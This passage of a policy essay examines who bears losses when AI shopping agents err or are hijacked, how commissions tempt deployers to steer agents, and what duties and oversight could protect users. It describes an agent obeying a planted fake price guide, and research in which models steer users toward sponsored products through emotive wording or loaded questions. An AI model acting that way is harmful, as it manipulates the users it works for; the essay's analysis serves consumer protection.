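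Sometimes the fault lies with someone outside the deal. Suppose a stranger posts a fake price guide online, the user's agent takes it as an instruction to pay 9,600, and a dealer accepts the offer. The user loses 600, but the dealer neither caused the loss nor knew about it.

Undoing this sale would waste money. If the car is worth 500 less after changing hands, and the dealer spends 200 on paperwork and a new advertisement, reversing the sale costs 700 to correct a loss of 600. If the deployer pays the user 600 instead, the dealer keeps his sale, and the deployer, which can fix the agent, has a reason to do so. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also suggests compensation for actions that are hard to undo.

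Compensation is less suitable when the user can't use what her agent bought. Suppose the hijacked agent pays 9,600 for a pickup that is worth only 6,000 to her, and the dealer could resell it for 8,800 after his costs. The deployer would have to pay her 3,600 to make up her loss. If the dealer instead took the pickup back and refunded her in full, he would lose 800, which the deployer could cover. He may want a little more for his trouble, but the deployer would save money by paying him anything less than 3,600, so they could likely agree on a price without anyone forcing him to take the pickup back.

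If the agent sent money to a thief, there is no sale to undo, and the thief has probably disappeared. The user's bank may not cover the loss. CBA, an American banking association, warns that new payment systems for agents may give consumers fewer protections. It has an interest in saying so, since its members run the existing systems, but the risk is a good reason for deployers to state before a purchase whether they will cover such a loss.

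Even if the deployer took every reasonable precaution and is as innocent as the dealer, someone has to bear the loss, and the deployer can spread it most easily. In the earlier example, compensating every victim in full would cost 60,000, or 6 per deal, before administrative costs. The deployer can add that to its fee or buy insurance, and it can recover the money from the wrongdoer if it can find him.

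*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests limiting moral hazard with insurance premiums and deductibles (the part of a loss that the insured person pays). A large deductible for users wouldn't help much, because they can't supervise bargaining they never see. It would make more sense to base deployers' premiums on how often their agents fail. It might be fair for a user to bear part of the loss if the deployer clearly warned her about the deal and she approved it anyway, though someone who has answered fifty similar questions that week may not have read the warning.

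## Protecting users when the deployer profits from the deal

The review of a deal depends heavily on the deployer, which keeps the log, helps with the investigation and may have to pay the user. If the deployer earned a commission on the sale, it has a reason to do all of this badly. The commission may also have influenced which car the agent found.

### What the deployer stands to gain

Suppose two dealers offer identical cars, one at 9,300 and the other at 9,000. The first pays the deployer a 3% commission and the second pays nothing. If the agent sends the user to the first dealer, the deployer earns 279 and the user loses 300. The dealer keeps 9,021, only 21 more than his competitor would have received, so nearly all of the user's loss goes to the deployer. The user may think the service is free, though her loss would pay for six CarEdge searches.

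The deployer gains less than the user loses, so the user could in theory pay the deployer 290 to ignore the commission, and both would be better off. But she can't offer that if she doesn't know the commission exists.

How the deployer earns its money makes a big difference:

| Source of the deployer's income | Income from the car at 9,300 | Income from the car at 9,000 | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
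| 3% from the first dealer only | 279 | 0 | 279 |
| 3% from both dealers | 279 | 270 | 9 |
| 3% of the saving on the list price | 33 | 6 | 27 |
| A flat fee of 50 from the user | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If both dealers pay the same commission rate, the deployer has little reason to prefer either. But it also has little reason to keep searching, because finding the cheaper car saves the user 300 and costs the deployer 9 in commission plus the cost of the computing time. The deployer earns nothing if the agent advises her to keep her old car.

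The third row assumes list prices of 10,400 and 9,200. A fee on savings aligns the deployer's interests with the user's while the agent haggles with one dealer. But when the agent chooses between dealers, the fee rewards picking the one with the more inflated list price.

Commissions can be much higher than 3%. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a report that the AI shopping service Daydream receives 20%.

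A deployer can also sell advertising. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* describes a hypothetical agent that picks one hotel and lists a few "sponsored" alternatives underneath, without changing its own choice. A less visible method is to put the advertisement in the text the agent reads. Time magazine already sells advertisements inside the simplified pages it provides for bots, though it is unclear what agents do with them.

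Some deployers have their own products to sell. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes MIT research that compares a shop's own agent to rented bowling shoes. Such an agent is convenient and works well in that shop, but it may never show the user a competitor's product. The alternative is an agent that the user controls and takes from shop to shop.

A deployer that serves both sides can influence how they divide the surplus. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) discusses an Oxford University analysis of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, drivers earned less per hour after inflation, and Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures. A company whose agents bargain for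 both buyer and seller would have similar information about what each will accept, although Uber's algorithm isn't itself a negotiating agent.

A deployer that sells a stronger agent at a higher price has another conflict of interest. It benefits if its basic agent is noticeably worse, and it can also sell the stronger agent to the dealer.

A deployer may lose its commission when a user returns what she bought. If she has 14 days to cancel and the deployer would have to give back 279, it has a reason not to remind her of the deadline. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that Muse can chase refunds for its users. This would create a conflict of interest if each refund also cancelled a fee owed to Meta.

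### What Meta and OpenAI say about fees and advertising

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he expected the company to profit from its AI agent, Muse, "by taking a small fee from transactions", according to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the company was also considering a fee when Muse saves someone money. Digiday reports that the merchant would pay the transaction fee.

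Meta also offers Muse for Small Business, which can talk to a firm's customers and manage its inventory. Meta could therefore run both the shopper's agent and the shop's agent, and collect a fee from the shop when the two agents agree on a deal.

Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Zuckerberg later predicted Muse would bring in more per American user than Meta's existing apps, which already earn several hundred dollars per user each year. He put the average purchase at $200. If Meta charged merchants 3%, it would earn $6 on each purchase and need 50 purchases a year from a user to make $300. Subscriptions could provide some of the revenue, since heavy users already pay $20 or $100 a month. But a target that high gives Meta a strong reason to want users to buy often, and from merchants that pay it.

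Digiday also reports that Meta says Muse carries no advertising. According to Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano*, Meta doesn't share users' Muse conversations with its advertising systems. Both commitments are useful, but neither prevents a merchant's fee from affecting which shop Muse chooses.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee and that their products would get no preference in the results. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, the ranking could take into account whether a merchant offered OpenAI's checkout. A merchant that paid the fee could therefore have an advantage over one that sold the same product without the checkout. A promise of neutral results needs to cover the choice of seller as well as product.

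### How readily models favour a sponsor

Models seem to steer users quite readily when a deployer tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only gently encouraged it. The paper repeated the test with twelve models and got a similar main result.

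The paper also tested four additions to a user's request. The most effective was about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 for ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. As the paper's title suggests, a user can ask for a table.

This defence takes little effort and is worth using, but it works only if the cheaper option reaches the model. If the deployer has already removed the 9,000 car from the search results, the table won't contain it.

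In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots helped people choose books, some of them sponsored. When instructed to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They were also 55 points less likely to add warnings or caveats to sponsored books, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the persuasion.

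Models that were not told to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way. So the bias came from the instructions, which an auditor could read if the deployer were required to keep them.

It is less clear how much this harmed the participants. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the experiments, which involved 2,012 people. Persuasion led substantially more people to choose a sponsored book than ordinary placement in search results did. But the share who would rather keep their book than take $1 did not decline significantly. Many people may have been happy with the sponsored book, or the measure may have been too crude. The harm is much easier to see when two cars are identical and one costs 300 more.

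An agent can also steer users by choosing which questions to ask. The same paper studies this in a synthetic test with no human shoppers. A car-buying agent might ask how much the user values a dealer warranty because only the dealer who pays commission offers one. It could then recommend that dealer's car based on the user's answer, without saying anything false.

A shop can steer even an agent that earns no commission. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock marketplace and found that small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its market share among AI buyers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), they also found that agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A marketplace could exploit this by endorsing its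 own products.

Researchers have studied favouritism towards a platform's own products mostly indirectly. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping sites that promote a random set of products, which could stand for the platform's own brand and never includes the product that suits the user best. Because this conflict is built in, the test can measure how well an agent resists steering but not how often real sites steer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had agents choose among Amazon sellers and compared their choices with Amazon's default seller. Models weighed price, ratings and delivery time very differently, and the paper suggests that agents designed around the user could counter the platform's default.

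The models in these tests were following researchers' instructions, so the results show that steering would be easy. They don't establish that Muse or any other commercial agent does it.

### Duties that could apply

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests before their own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the American rule that human agents must "act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". As with a bribe under English law, an agent who breaks this duty by secretly taking money from the other side generally has to hand over that money, which here would be the 279.

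*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) says that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. That is right about the software, but the deployer may still owe the user a fiduciary duty under ordinary agency law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions from the deployer could breach the principle of loyalty if they conflict with the user's. An agent that finds a car the user loves but ignores a cheaper listing for the same car is both helpful and disloyal.

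American stockbrokers have a more specific duty, called best execution. Under FINRA's Rule 5310, a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a customer's order, so that the price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions. The factors that determine whether a broker was diligent include the size of the order, how easily the broker could get quotes and how many markets it checked. At least once a quarter, a broker that doesn't review each order individually must compare the quality of its trades with what other markets offered.

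The rule lets brokers take payments from the firms that execute their customers' trades, as long as customers still get best execution. In 2020, the SEC accused Robinhood, a broker that charged no commission, of misleading customers about these payments and giving them worse prices. The SEC said the worse prices cost customers $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

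Rule 5310 covers only securities, and cars are harder to compare than shares. But the rule requires a diligent search, which a deployer can also do for cars. A similar rule could require the deployer to show how many dealers its agent contacted and why the agent rejected any cheaper car that met the user's criteria.

Britain's leading case on loyalty is the Supreme Court's 2025 judgment in Hopcraft v Close Brothers and two related appeals, which concerned car dealers who took commissions from lenders. A lower court had ruled that the dealers owed the buyers a duty of loyalty. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that duty arises only when someone undertakes to act for another person and set their own interests aside. The dealers had never undertaken this, and the buyers' trust in them was not enough to create the duty.

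One of the buyers, Marcus Johnson, still won under a separate law against unfair credit relationships. The lender had paid the dealer a commission of about £1,651, or 55% of the total charge for the credit, and the paperwork hid a commercial tie between them. The court ordered the lender to pay Johnson that amount plus interest. That law applies only to credit, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent took a commission on a car she bought outright.

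The judgment suggests a deployer's position will depend on what it undertakes to do. A shop's own assistant resembles the dealers, because everyone can see the shop wants to sell. A service that offers to bargain for the buyer looks much more like someone who has promised loyalty. A general assistant such as Muse is somewhere in between.

### Whether providers should owe a fiduciary duty

The main argument for imposing a duty on deployers is that they control the agent. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this argument about developers of AI assistants, and adds that the duty becomes more demanding as more falls under the developer's discretion. A user who searches a shop herself can scroll past the sponsored results, but Manchon and his co-authors point out that when she sends an agent, she doesn't see the products it left out.

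A broad duty can also cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet. A rule that requires a "Sponsored" label doesn't prohibit loaded questions or a search that stops early, but both could breach a duty of loyalty.

One objection is that deployers who can't take money from merchants have to charge users, and some people who would benefit from an agent won't pay for one. This is a real drawback, though users of free agents may already be paying for them through higher prices, as in the car example.

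A second objection is that an agent provider has millions of clients whose interests conflict. If two users want the same car, the company can't put both first. Law firms avoid this by turning some clients away, which would make little sense for a shopping app. The provider can keep the two users' information separate and apply the same rules to both, but that is a weaker promise than the loyalty a lawyer owes a client.

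The duty may also be too vague to follow. A cautious provider might have its agent ask the user about every choice, or always pick the cheapest car because that is easy to defend. Another provider could defeat the law by getting users to accept a waiver buried in its terms. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that companies, too, would benefit from clearer liability rules and from some protection when their agents make accidental mistakes.

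A narrow duty answers most of these objections. It would apply only while the agent chooses a seller or bargains for the user, not when it writes her emails. Mistakes wouldn't breach the duty, and the provider could still show advertisements elsewhere and charge for its service. But it couldn't let a payment influence the agent's choice, and it would have to hand over any payment it hid. For large purchases, the user shouldn't be able to waive the duty in advance.

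Even a clear duty needs a penalty for breaching it. If a deployer only has to return the commissions that users discover, it will keep the rest.

### Who watches the deployer

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an inspector's honesty can depend on who hires them. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

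Deployers of shopping agents would also be tempted to choose a lenient auditor. The designs below differ in what they can prevent and how a deployer could get around them.

| Design | What it can stop | Main cost | How a deployer could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Commissions that users don't know about | The user's attention | Vague wording, or a notice that comes after she has decided |
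| Ban on payment from counterparties | Paid ranking and commissions | Users have to pay for the service | Calling the payment a marketing or data fee; favouring its own products |
| Separate agents for the two sides | Leaks between the buyer's agent and the seller's | Duplicate systems and less shared data | Using one ranking model or one sales target for both |
| Logs held by the user or a third party | Deleted or altered evidence | Storage, and a risk to privacy | Removing sellers before the log begins |
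| Outside auditors | Patterns that no single user can see | Skilled staff and access to the agent | Choosing a lenient auditor; behaving well only during tests |
| Published execution statistics | Persistently poor prices | Collecting comparable data | Choosing a flattering benchmark, or hiding bad deals in an average |
| Second agent from another provider | Missed or hidden offers | Another fee, and another company with the user's data | Blocking the second agent's access |
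| Independent dispute body | A deployer judging complaints against itself | Staff and case fees | Excluding it in the terms; handing over logs slowly |

For each design, the safest choice of who appoints, pays and informs the overseer would be:

| Design | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nobody; the user is the overseer | The user, in time | The deployer |
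| Ban on payment | The state, through a regulator | Taxpayers, or a levy on deployers | Merchants' accounts as well as the deployer's |
| Separate agents | A regulator names a monitor | The deployer, at a rate the regulator sets | Records of who used which data |
| Independent logs | The user chooses the holder | The user, or a levy | The deployer's software, during the deal |
| Auditors | A regulator, at random | A fund that all deployers pay into | Independent logs and the auditor's own test purchases |
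| Statistics | A regulator chooses the measures | The deployer | The deployer, with checks against merchants' records |
| Second agent | The user | The user | Its own search |
| Dispute body | An independent board | A levy and case fees on deployers | The user, the dealer and the log holder |

Disclosure is the cheapest design and the one regulators try first. It works best when it tells users the amount of money at stake for the deployer as they choose: "We earn 279 if you buy this car and nothing if you buy the one at 9,000." General warnings are much weaker and may backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

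AI agents add a new problem, which is that they may present sponsorship as a sign of a product's quality or relevance, as models sometimes did in the book experiment. The deployer should therefore disclose sponsorship in fixed wording that the model can't edit. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* also points out that advice such as "check reviews before buying" may be neutral or may promote a particular review site, so it's hard to know what to label.

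Banning commissions removes the deployer's incentive rather than just disclosing it. At the end of 2012, Britain stopped investment advisers from taking commission on new retail investments. Advisers had to charge their clients instead, and many people with small sums to invest found advice too expensive. Shopping agents cost much less to run than human advisers. A deployer taking 3% on twelve $200 purchases a year would earn $72, which a subscription of $6 a month would replace. A deployer could also pass its commissions on to users in full. The user who paid 9,300 would then get 279 back, reducing her loss to 21.

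Separating the two sides' agents matters most when one company runs both. The buyer's limit and the seller's minimum should be kept in different systems, and no model should learn from both. Otherwise the company could learn to settle at the price that earns it the most while keeping both sides coming back. Muse has a "security agent" that checks its actions against the user's permissions, according to The Paypers. This may catch a hijacking, but Meta runs both Muse and the security agent, and an overpriced purchase that the user has approved would probably pass the check.

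An independent log prevents the deployer from editing the evidence once a dispute begins. The deployer's software can send each offer to an outside holder as it arrives, or send only a hash of each message if the messages are too private to share. The hash would expose any later change to the message. The log has to include the full search results, which an auditor can check by sending in test buyers and searching the same market separately.

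Statistics have to be detailed enough to reveal steering. Suppose a deployer's agents buy cars costing about 9,000, and the deployer steers one purchase in ten, making each steered user overpay by 300. The average overpayment across all purchases is 30, which looks like noise. But if all the steered purchases are from dealers who pay commission, and those dealers make 20% of the sales, their customers overpay by an average of 150. American brokers already publish reports on where they send orders and what payments they receive. Deployers could likewise publish the prices their users pay, separating sellers that pay the deployer from sellers that don't.

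A second agent is the only design here that can protect an individual user before she signs. Suppose the deployer's agent steers 5% of car purchases toward deals that cost the user $300 more, and another provider's agent finds the cheaper car in 60% of those cases. The second agent then saves an average of $9 per purchase, so it is worth using if it costs less than that. At the same rates, the average saving on a $200 purchase with a $6 overpayment is 18 cents.

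The second agent should run on a different model and earn nothing from the sellers. It also needs access to the sellers' sites. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a judge initially blocked Perplexity's shopping tool. Manchon and his co-authors report that an appeals court cancelled that order in August 2026, reasoning that a user who tells an agent to act is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The case continues, so shops may still win more power to keep such agents out.

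A dispute body is necessary because the other designs mostly produce evidence, and someone has to act on it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a good model. Consumers use it for free, the industry funds it, and a firm must obey its decision if the consumer accepts it. But it covers only financial services. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites the Mills Review, an independent review for Britain's financial regulator, which found that around a quarter of British consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual complaint routes won't apply. GoCardless has a commercial interest in this gap in consumer protection, since it sells bank payments and wants agents to use regulated payment systems like its own, but the gap does exist.

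### The UK regulators and Muse

When Muse arrived in Britain, regulators faced their first big test of a personal agent from a company with an interest in what people buy. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a joint letter the four sent to ministers on 16 November 2026. The regulators expect firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess a product when it changes.

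In a joint statement summarised by Lewis Silkin, the same regulators told businesses to consider how they disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right.

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, and the CMA said the same day that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions. *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (Media Drum World, 2026) cites a WIRED report that the terms now require Meta to provide Muse with "reasonable skill and care", but also state that its answers may be wrong and that it may not complete tasks as intended. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that the regulator now needs to examine how Muse works in practice.

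The new wording is useful because users can point to it, although British law already requires this standard of care. It doesn't address loyalty to the user, so an agent could search skilfully and carefully for the merchant that pays Meta the most. An earlier CMA discussion paper, summarised by the National Law Review, warns that deployers may have commercial incentives to steer users. If they do steer them, unfair trading law, which the CMA can enforce, may apply.

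Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, which enforces data protection law. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive said the scheme would let it scrutinise the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The state appoints and funds the ICO, which makes it independent of Meta in both respects, but it may still depend on Meta for information because the scheme is voluntary. Writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says that guidance will follow in spring 2027 and that the ICO will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy. He advises users to start by giving the agent limited access and to check what it remembers.

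In its statement of 24 November, the FCA named no company. It said a business needs authorisation if its agent carries out regulated activities such as payment services, credit broking or financial advice, even if the business calls itself a technology provider. The Paypers reports that the FCA also told regulated firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all. Muse's British version can't see users' bank balances or give personalised financial guidance. Meta told Reuters that it would obtain any necessary licences before connecting Muse to banks.

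Meta had declined the FCA's suggestion of a joint test before the launch. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* reports that the FCA wanted to see how Muse behaves with ordinary consumers, particularly when it makes purchases. The FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, said such tests take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only in October. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators. The timing may explain why there was no test before November, but it doesn't prevent one now.

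Another agent did go through the FCA's testing scheme. It bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's through Lloyds Bank and the payment firm TrueLayer, with limits on each payment and on the monthly total. Muse reportedly pays with the customer's bank card, which Media Drum World notes has no such limits built in for the agent.

The Legal 500's article says a firm may need a new legal assessment when an update gives an agent more access or removes a confirmation step. A new source of income should also be a reason for one. If Meta begins charging merchants in Britain, for example, Muse could start to favour different shops without gaining any new abilities.

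### Protections for small and large purchases

Protecting a $200 purchase as thoroughly as a car would cost more than it saved. A reasonable minimum for small purchases, and a fuller set for large ones, would be:

| Protection | Small purchases | Large purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from sellers | One published rate for all sellers, shown to the user in money | None, unless the user receives the full amount |
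| Search | The ranking software can't see who pays | The same, plus quotes from at least three sellers and a reason for rejecting any cheaper match |
| Approval | A spending limit, with confirmation above it | The user sees the competing offers before she signs |
| Records | The user gets the offers and the receipt | An independent holder also keeps the full log for three years |
| Outside check | Random audits of pooled deals, and published prices | The same, plus a second agent or a human quote before purchase |
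| Duty | Reasonable care and no hidden payments | Loyalty in choosing and bargaining, which the user can't waive in advance |
| Complaints | A quick refund for small proven losses, then the dispute body | The dispute body, with power to demand the log and order repayment |

With the earlier figures, the second agent saves an average of 3% of the possible overpayment (5% × 60%). If it costs 2 to run, it is worth running only when the possible overpayment exceeds about 67. An overpayment of 300 on a 9,000 car is about 3.3% of the price, so at that rate the check would pay for itself only on purchases above roughly 2,000.

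Regular small purchases also need a yearly check. An agent that spends 200 a week on groceries spends 10,400 a year. If steering added 3% to each order, the user would lose about 300 a year, as much as on the overpriced car.
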